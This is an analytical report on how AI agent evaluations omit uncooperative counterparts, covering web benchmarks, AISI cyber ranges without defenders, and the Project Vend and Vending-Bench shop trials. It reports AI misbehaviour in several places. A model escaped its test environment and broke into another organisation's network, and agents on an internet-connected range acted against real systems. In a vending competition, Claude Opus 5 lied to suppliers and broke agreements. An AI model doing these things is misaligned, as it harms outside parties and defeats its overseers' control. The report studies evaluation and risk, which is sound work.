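Agent A's score changes by five points, and the ranking reverses. The score changes more when a larger share of tasks is blocked. If sites refused agent A on one task in five and it still completed 75% of the rest, counting refusals as failures would give it a score of 60%.

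Counting a site's refusal as a failure reflects the outcome for the user, since someone who wanted a hotel room still does not have one. But it gives developers a reason to disguise their agents. Müller credits part of Browser Use's progress to "the stealthiest browser infrastructure", and on a benchmark that includes every task, stealth can raise the score just as skill can. When the refusal is lawful, an agent that stops has behaved properly, and it would be odd to rank it lower for that.

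Excluding tasks on sites that block agents is fairer for comparing skill, provided every agent faces the same remaining tasks. But as more sites put up barriers, the benchmark is increasingly limited to cooperative sites. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) dropped a TripAdvisor task because the site had begun to block automated access. If testers keep dropping blocked sites each year, scores can rise while agents become less useful on the web as a whole.

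Testers can avoid both problems by separately reporting success on the open tasks, the share of tasks refused, and whether the agent declared itself. Readers can then work out either of the other scores. *WebFovea* (2026) comes close by sorting 100 live tasks by outcome. Its agent answered about 55 correctly, 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network, and in 13 tasks the reference answer was outdated or used a different definition. The score is about 55% on all the tasks, 65% without the unreachable sites, and 77% without the 13 disputed answers as well. All three figures are approximate and probably generous, because the categories overlap slightly and the 55 counts each task's best result over several runs.

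Testers should also record what an agent does after a refusal. In *ClawBench* (2026), an agent told to apply for a flat through Zillow, a property site, could not pass a bot check. It tried a different rental site, got as far as the search box and stopped without applying. The test counted this as a failure, partly because the agent had left the required site. The agent would have earned no more credit for telling the user that Zillow had blocked it, although the user could then have submitted the application themselves.

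## Cyber tests on networks that nobody defends

Tests of hacking ability usually leave out the people who defend a network, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Similarly, a benchmark that leaves out websites that block bots makes a web agent look more useful than it is. Developers read hacking scores when deciding whether to release a model, and officials read them when deciding how strongly to warn hospitals and companies about it.

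### What a cyber range contains

A cyber range is a practice network of simulated computers. The tester gives a model a goal, such as taking control of the whole network, and the model must plan a long series of steps and recover by itself when one fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built several ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

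In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and experts have arranged the weaknesses to form a complete route to the goal. These networks are cooperative in the sense used here because such a route is guaranteed to exist, which is not true of a real company's network.

On a well-defended network, software logs activity and raises alerts, and somebody reads them. That person can disconnect a machine or close an account during the attack, so an attacker who is noticed can lose access. Such defenders are uncooperative counterparts. A network with strong access controls but nobody monitoring it is merely non-cooperative.

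AISI says that its ranges lack "active defenders and defensive tooling" and do not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview can attack a well-defended system.

### Results from April to December 2026

Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did considerably better. The table shows how many attempts reached the final goal; blank cells mean no count is available.

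| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none | |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the simulation, called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route, so nobody knew beforehand whether a way in existed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," in a post quoted in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’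 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. This difference does not isolate the effect of cooperation, because AISI removed the planted route and strengthened the security at the same time, making the environment less helpful and the task harder.

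Zero Energy still made attacks easier for the models in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range's machines ran automatic protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to incidents. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold.

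Other omissions may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no employees to make mistakes and none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in real organisations. It was also smaller than most company networks, so the attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search.

OpenAI's normal safeguards, which make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, were off throughout. A company can hire a security team to defend its network, but only the developer can restore the model's safeguards.

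### The same networks with a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of defenders because it compares the same scenarios with and without them. An AI attacker succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks, depending on the scenario, and 0–55% of the time when AI agents defended the networks.

The drop is large, but these figures do not show how large it was in any one scenario. Success could have fallen from 100% to zero in one and stayed at 55% in another. Even at its best, the result does not guarantee safety in general, since an attacker that gets in half the time would worry most companies.

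Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes the findings with the claim of "100% prevention" in military networks. The claim describes the most favourable scenarios, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that AI defenders work. On a practice network, the defenders could also disconnect any suspicious machine without disrupting anyone's work, an advantage that defenders of real networks lack. In a hospital, the same decision might cut off a ward's patient records.

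*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, an experiment in which both sides use AI agents without restriction probably overstates how well such agents would protect a network today. The experiment also does not measure whether a human security team would do better or worse than the agents.

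### What a penalty for being noticed changes

Defenders can stop an attack in progress, but they can also prevent the next one. A simple calculation shows how much the second effect matters. Suppose an attacker succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and after each failure the defenders shut it out for good with probability *q*. If it otherwise keeps trying, its chance of eventually getting in is

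*p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

Take *p* = 30%, the rate at which the first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. The values of *q* are invented.

| Chance of being shut out after a failure | Chance of eventually getting in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

So a score of 3 in 10 means near-certain success against a network where the model can fail and retry without consequences, but a 30% chance against one that allows a single attempt. Retries are cheap enough to be practical. The Decoder reports that one full-length run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that performed roughly as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5.

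The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that defenders act only between them. In practice, defenders would also lower *p* by interrupting some attempts, while an attacker might raise it by learning from its failures.

AISI recorded the alerts on its earlier ranges, but they did not affect the scores, according to a passage from its research paper quoted in dgavey's forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The passage adds that a model that gets further while setting off many alerts may be a lesser threat. Two models with equal scores could therefore pose different risks to a company with a security team.

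### Epoch AI's review of the Mythos claims

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software weaknesses, but sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, where Epoch AI considers the advance clear.

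Its conclusions about finding weaknesses were less certain. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

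AISI's ranges contributed to the seven-month figure, so some of the evidence for the jump comes from undefended networks. This does not undermine the comparison much, because no model faced defenders on those ranges, and Mythos Preview also made a large gain on ExploitBench, which keeps standard software protections switched on. The comparison would be misleading only if defenders hampered Mythos Preview much more than its rivals, for instance because it set off more alerts.

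The index is less informative about the chance of a successful attack. None of the tests, as Epoch AI describes them, has a live defender, and some allow many retries. OpenAI's internal ranges count a scenario as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass such a scenario about 81% of the time, but that figure is misleading unless the attacker can keep trying after the first failure.

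### How well defended real networks are

If many real networks have nobody monitoring them, an undefended range is a fair model of them. Britain's NCSC, in *Cyber chief*, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributes the danger to flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long, rather than to new kinds of attack.

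Over two weeks, AISI staff used leading models to check a test copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found several real problems, including a serious configuration error that nobody had noticed. This shows that a defended system can still have a way in, although the staff had permission and worked from the inside, so it was not a successful attack.

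AI systems also got into real networks in 2026. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes one such case from July, involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a model left its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. The consultancy adds that by mid-August, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

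In September, attacks had not yet risen to match the rise in AI capability. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's assessment that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that their activity was easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

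This evidence supports both views of the ranges. If the attacks were easy to detect and still caused incidents, many victims either were not watching or did not respond in time, as on an undefended range. But if ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks, results from such a range should not apply to organisations that take those precautions. The attackers also mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, so their record is weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra would do without its safeguards.

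Incident reports have no count of failed attempts and may omit the quietest successes. They cannot supply the success rate that the ranges lack.

Attackers choose their targets, so weakly defended networks may make up a larger share of attacks than of networks, and the weighted average described earlier uses the share of attacks. A criminal looking for any victim who will pay can move on from a company with a security team. A defended range is the better model for a spy who wants one particular ministry's files and so can't switch to an easier target.

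### Is a permissive test an upper bound?

One position holds that developers should base safety decisions on tests that give the model every advantage. If the model fails without safeguards or defenders in its way, it should also fail under harder conditions, and the developer can release it with some confidence. If it succeeds, the developer takes precautions before anyone knows how it would fare against a real security team. Unneeded precautions delay a useful product, but wrongly judging a model safe could lead to attacks that nobody can undo.

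OpenAI's rules partly follow this logic. One criterion for its highest risk level, "Critical", is whether a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets users who want broader access for security work.

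Supporters of permissive tests can justify calling them an "upper bound" only by showing that they are at least as favourable as real conditions in every respect that matters. AISI's ranges do not meet this standard. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept rising with computing budget, with no plateau observed. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. A human expert working alongside it might also have helped. Its failure therefore offers little reassurance.

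AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, but the results could still overstate success against a monitored network. The absence of defenders raises the score relative to what an attacker could expect in practice, while the limited budget and lack of human help lower it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on real-world success.

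Giving the model every advantage can also be unsafe. In an earlier evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming. Zero Energy had no internet access, which was a sensible precaution but makes it less of an upper bound on what the model can do.

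The opposing view is that permissive scores mislead people who must judge actual risk. A hospital deciding how much to spend on monitoring needs to know how much it would help, and 12 successes in 12 undefended runs don't show that. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government paper, acknowledges that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance. Permissive tests also stop being informative once every leading model passes. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models.

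Critics who want to rely on defended tests have to show that the defenders in those tests resemble real ones, including understaffed teams that don't read Friday's alerts until Monday. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, an attack that began on Friday evening would be over by Saturday morning. Critics would also need to measure success rates at several levels of defence and estimate how often attackers meet each level. They would have to repeat the tests as models improve, because the NCSC warns that future attack tools may be harder to detect.

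*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that defended tests will stay difficult because attackers and defenders draw on the same improving models. That is plausible on a practice network, but Chismon thinks attackers will gain more in the short term. A low score against today's AI defender would be a poor reason to release a model that people will use against organisations with no such defender.

The permissive test is the better starting point for a release decision, provided its users treat a failure as provisional. Estimating harm also requires a defended test on the same network. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy has only the automatic part of that. Its next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from an existing foothold, which should show how much the accidental head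 start helped. Measuring what defenders contribute would require two more runs, one with a security team and one without.

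## AI shopkeepers and customers who bargain or deceive

Cyber ranges leave out the people who would oppose the model, and the first simulated shops largely did too. A shopkeeper's customers have their own interests, including paying less. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, put similar agents in charge of a simulated vending machine and a real office shop. The simulated customers could not haggle, but people in the real shop haggled, lied and forged documents, often for fun.

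By the definitions used here, a customer who asks for a discount is non-cooperative, because she only wants a better price. One who invents a company rule to get the discount is uncooperative. These customers gained from the agent's mistakes, unlike the impatient and vague customers in the service tests, who wanted the agent to do its job properly.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent finds wholesalers through a web search and emails them, and GPT-4o writes their replies using real information about each company. Orders arrive a few days later, and a second AI agent, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

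A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink sells ten cans a day at its reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5 (invented figures). Raising the price 25%, to $2.50, reduces sales by 1.5 × 25% = 37.5%, to about six cans. The program also adjusts sales for the day, season, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

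These customers buy less when prices rise, but they never ask for a discount and always pay. The suppliers are even more cooperative, because they answer overnight and send what the agent ordered.

The agent's score is its net worth, which is its cash, any money still in the machine, and unsold stock valued at the price the agent paid. Each model had five runs. One person, who had never seen the task, did it once for five hours.

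| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

This scoring overrates an agent that buys too much, because it values unsold stock at what it cost. A real shopkeeper can't assume the stock is worth that much. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In its highest-scoring run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from storage.

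In the worst runs, the agent failed even though nobody was working against it. Typically, it assumed that an order had arrived on the morning it was due, found nothing to stock and never recovered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once declared its business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention" over goods that the supplier had delivered.

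### The first month in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025, under the name Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message the agent on Slack. Andon Labs stocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

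The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into numerous discount codes, which others then used to get lower prices themselves. The agent also gave away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee's joke request had started a craze for the cubes, and the agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. Selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

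Some of the agent's failures did not involve hard bargaining. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Another pointed out that the agent was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, but the agent kept the price. Both customers were very cooperative. For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

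The contrast with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average profit in the simulation therefore reflects bad management and a different model as well as less cooperative customers. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. This does little harm when the user and the agent share a goal, but it costs a shopkeeper money.

The problem also occurred at other offices. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines at AI and AI-adjacent companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in to help.

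### Better tools and tired customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before giving a quote. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval.

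Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which cost the shop the full price. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, and gives more credit to the compulsory checks.

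According to Anthropic, it also helped that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Since the tools, the models and the customers' behaviour all changed over the same months, nobody can say how much of the 80% fall was due to better oversight. The same doubt applies to a later remark by Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, who told Fortune (2026) that the office machine was doing so well that it was boring.

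Employees who tried new tricks still succeeded. During a vote on the chief executive's name, someone claimed without evidence that a whole department supported one suggestion. The shop agent believed this and eventually announced that a human colleague was the new chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to lock in a price for onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

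### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

After its own staff lost interest in breaking the system, Anthropic invited Wall Street Journal journalists to try. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025, described the trial in an article republished by To Vima. The agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 by itself, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

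The first version, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people used it. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another claimed that the agent had broken a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Every price dropped to zero. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them away. By that point it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

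After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company charter and fake board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making activity. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

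The second version could therefore resist haggling but not forgery. A similar setup in Anthropic's offices had few loss-making weeks, which suggests that the result depended heavily on who the customers were. Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation, that the growing chat history had filled the model's working memory and made it lose track of its instructions. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a customer who argues for 140 messages also fills the memory. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

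The newsroom also shows a weakness in the weighted average described earlier, which treats encounters as separate. One journalist's success made the goods free for everybody. A shop could fail this way even if nearly all its customers were honest. If each of 70 people had an independent 2% chance of talking the prices down to zero, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or 76%.

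### Simulated suppliers who cheat

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of Andon Labs' simulation adds adversarial suppliers who may overcharge or mislead the agent, failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year. The score is the final money balance, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts.

The web page *Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in late November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with $5,478 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $3,839. Around the same time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was giving away the Journal's snacks.

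The contrast may be partly because the difficulty came from suppliers in the simulation and from customers in the office shop. In the first phase of Project Vend, the wholesaler was friendly and the customers caused the trouble. In Vending-Bench 2, the suppliers cheat, and the customers cause trouble mainly by asking for refunds. An agent could learn to reject an inflated quote and still give in to a colleague with a forged document. You can't tell from the final balance which of these skills the agent has. *AutoVend* (2026), which lists five other tests of simulated shops, also criticizes scoring only the outcome.

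In a later version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). A balance earned this way depends on how trusting the rivals are, and scoring by balance rewards the agent for conduct that a real owner might have to answer for in court.

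### Office pranksters and ordinary shoppers

Field trials are not necessarily more realistic than simulations. Anthropic calls its employees "not entirely typical customers", and says they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. The journalists had been invited to break the system and had a story to write. They had nothing to lose by tricking the agent, and the newsroom machine had no locks. Few people would send a shop 140 messages for a free bag of crisps, so these trials probably overstate what an ordinary office would get from the agent. They also covered only one newsroom and a handful of offices, and the system kept changing while they ran.

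Andon Market, which Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026, serves the general public. Luna, an agent powered by Claude, manages it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop still open in September, but empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna's original $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk told another reporter that two customers had come in during the first hour of his shift, neither of whom bought anything.

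These visitors didn't cheat Luna, but they were non-cooperative in the simplest sense because they had no use for its board games and soap dispensers. Vending-Bench hardly tests for this, because GPT-4o assigns each product a normal level of sales and the customers turn up every day.

The staff are counterparts too. The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's orders to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended, which probably protects the shop from some of its manager's mistakes. Another worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and had to be reminded of it before dismissing the worker.

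The agent running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). When it suggested using a high-speed oven, the baristas warned that the eggs would probably explode. Even so, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the first two weeks favourably. Novelty may have raised sales by attracting customers who wanted to see a café run by an AI, whereas in Anthropic's office it had attracted pranksters.

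### Job negotiations with 290 people

None of the shop trials put simulated and human customers in the same situation. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for conversations in which the person's and the AI's goals only partly overlap. It compared 2,000 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o with an experiment on 290 people.

In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiates with an AI hiring manager over salary and starting date, each of which is worth points. In the high-stakes version, every point the candidate gains is one the manager loses. In the low-stakes version, the date matters less to the candidate than to the manager. The candidate can give up 800 points on the date, which gives the manager 2,400, and ask for a better salary in return. In the other three, the AI has a reason to hide something. For example, a sales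 agent earns more by not mentioning that a product is unsuitable.

The researchers varied the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability and attention to the other person's beliefs. They also varied its transparency, meaning whether the person could sometimes see its written reasoning. They set how outgoing and agreeable each simulated person was, and measured the same traits in real participants by questionnaire.

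| Scenario | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, both versions | Personality mattered most | The AI's traits mattered most, especially transparency |
| Selling a product | Transparency lowered the AI's rated truthfulness | Transparency raised it |
| Hiding professional interests | Mostly weak or moderate effects | Ratings by a model and by participants often conflicted |
| Playing down travel restrictions | Transparency improved communication | Transparency improved communication |

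The truthfulness ratings for the sales scenario come from a language model that read the conversations. The participants judged the transparent sales agent less truthful, perhaps because its reasoning revealed that it had something to gain. Simulated and human results agreed best in the travel scenario, although participants there also found the AI less truthful when it was transparent. In the hiring scenarios, being outgoing helped both simulated and real candidates.

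Agreeable simulated candidates negotiated worse deals, but the experiment could hardly test this on people because only 25 of the 290 participants counted as disagreeable, nine of them in the hiring scenarios. The finding that personality matters less with real people may therefore partly reflect who signed up. Each scenario had 58 participants, about 12 for each of the five AI settings, and the statistical method doesn't test whether individual effects could be due to chance.

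The study compares what influenced the conversations, not how often the AI succeeded, so it provides no cooperation gap. It shows that a simulation can mislead a designer about which changes to an agent are worth making. A designer who trusted the simulated sales conversations would hide the agent's reasoning to make it more truthful, but the model's ratings of the conversations with real people suggest that doing so makes it less truthful.

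## How test designers can measure and correct for cooperation

Anyone testing a face scanner has to decide how the people in front of it should behave. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2021) describes three types of test, which differ in how much the tester controls that behaviour.

| | Technology test | Scenario test | Operational test |
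|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester runs | Stored recordings through an algorithm | A complete system with recruited subjects in a realistic setting | An installed system with its actual users |
| Subjects' behaviour | Fixed at the time of recording | Controlled, or varied on purpose | Uncontrolled |
| Repeatable | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Closest AI equivalent | A set of exam questions | Recruited people playing customers | Robotaxis on public roads |

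Most biometric tests are technology or scenario tests, according to ISO/IEC. In an operational test, people behave as they normally would, but the tester may not know who they are and so can't always tell which results are right.

The results of a technology test depend on how the subjects behaved when they were recorded. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on recordings from the 2022 police trial in London and Cardiff, which had tested NEC's. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, Corsight's software recognised participants 89% of the time, the same share as NEC's at its default threshold. Both figures depend on the instructions participants received in 2022, such as not to look down at a phone. The report repeats these instructions so that a police force can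 judge how far the 89% applies to its own streets.

A simulated customer doesn't fit any of the three types exactly. It responds live, like a recruited subject, but a program generates its behaviour. ISO/IEC requires testers who use artificial data to justify its use, describe how they made it, and report the results separately from those for real data. Artificial images may favour systems that model faces the same way as the program that made them, much as IDM traffic may favour a planner that uses the same formula.

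### Rules that carry over to AI tests

Several of the standard's other rules also apply to AI tests with little change.

| Rule for biometric tests | Equivalent for AI tests |
|---|---|
| Report how the testers recruited, trained and instructed the subjects, and how closely they resemble the target population | Publish the simulated user's prompt, model and version, what it knows, and whether it can leave |
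| Exclude people whose data helped to develop or tune the system | Do not test an agent on the simulated users that trained it |
| Report abnormal cases left out of the analysis | Report websites that refused the agent and conversations that the testers discarded |
| Give an overall score only if it reflects the system's use, and explain how it was derived | Publish the weights and the reason for them |

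The first measure, reporting which model played the customer, takes almost no effort. An agent's score in the shop tasks varied with that model, so a score published without this detail is hard to compare with any other.

Some of the standard's practice does not transfer to AI evaluation. ISO/IEC's draft of the same standard (2019) excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 6* (2012), which covers operational tests, excludes vulnerability testing. Biometric testers can test attacks separately, but an AI shopkeeper receives forged documents and ordinary requests in the same chat, so its testers need results for both.

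For systems that capture people without their deliberate participation, the standard recommends that subjects behave as if unaware of the capture. It suggests recording them over a long period and identifying them with radio tags. The nearest AI equivalent would be to record consenting users while they do their own tasks, rather than ask them to play a role for twenty minutes.

Video surveillance has its own biometric standards, but AI testing has no settled equivalent. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* belongs to the 30137 series, which includes a framework for performance testing and procedures for establishing who is really in the video. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37's *SC 37 Business Plan 2023* (2024) also lists a separate method for evaluating how users' interaction with a system affects its performance.

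### ChatBench: the same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned a technology test into a scenario test. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement, all from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question 50 times without a human user. The researchers then gave the same questions to people recruited online, who had to consult one of the two models before answering but could type whatever they liked to it.

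The main study had 650 participants. Some tried each question alone before opening the chatbot, and the others used it from the start. Including two pilot studies, the dataset has 7,336 conversations and about 144,000 answers.

Language models are often tested on exams in a format that lets them reply only with a letter. In one study, accuracy in that format differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model reply in its own words reduced the difference to 10 points. So about half of the apparent effect of adding a person came from the answer format, which a designer can change without recruiting anybody.

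The remaining difference varied from question to question, so a designer could not correct for it by subtracting a constant. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy on its own and users' accuracy with it was only about 0.45. If both sets of answers had come from the same distribution, random variation would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding how well people did without AI raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63.

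GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models. It was 25 points when the models worked alone, 9 among people who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 among those who had first tried the question themselves. A company that saw only the 25-point lead might pay for the larger model when the smaller one would serve its users nearly as well.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
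| Questions on which users did worse than the model alone | 57% | 39% |
| Questions on which users did better than the model alone | 15% | 44% |
| **When the model alone was always right but the user ended up wrong** | | |
| Model gave the right answer in the conversation | 36% | 23% |
| Model gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| Model gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

Only 34% of conversations went as the exam format assumes: the user passed on the question almost word for word, the model answered, and the user submitted that answer. When users got questions wrong that the model could always answer alone, they had often asked something related but different, or left out a fact needed for the calculation. By the rule used earlier, these users were less cooperative than the exam, because they had the full question on the screen and could have supplied what was missing.

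Users also improved on the models. People who first answered alone and then used the AI corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. When users correctly answered questions that a model nearly always failed by itself, the model had given them the right answer in nearly half of cases, so their wording or follow-up questions probably helped. GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these percentages are approximate. Participants also earned ten cents per correct quiz answer, and they might have typed more or less carefully when asking a question of their own.

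### Training a simulator on real conversations

Chang and colleagues then asked whether a simulated user could replace the participants. They trained GPT-4o on the human conversations about 60% of the questions and had it hold new conversations about the rest. The table shows how well several methods predicted people's accuracy on these unseen questions, with average error in percentage points.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
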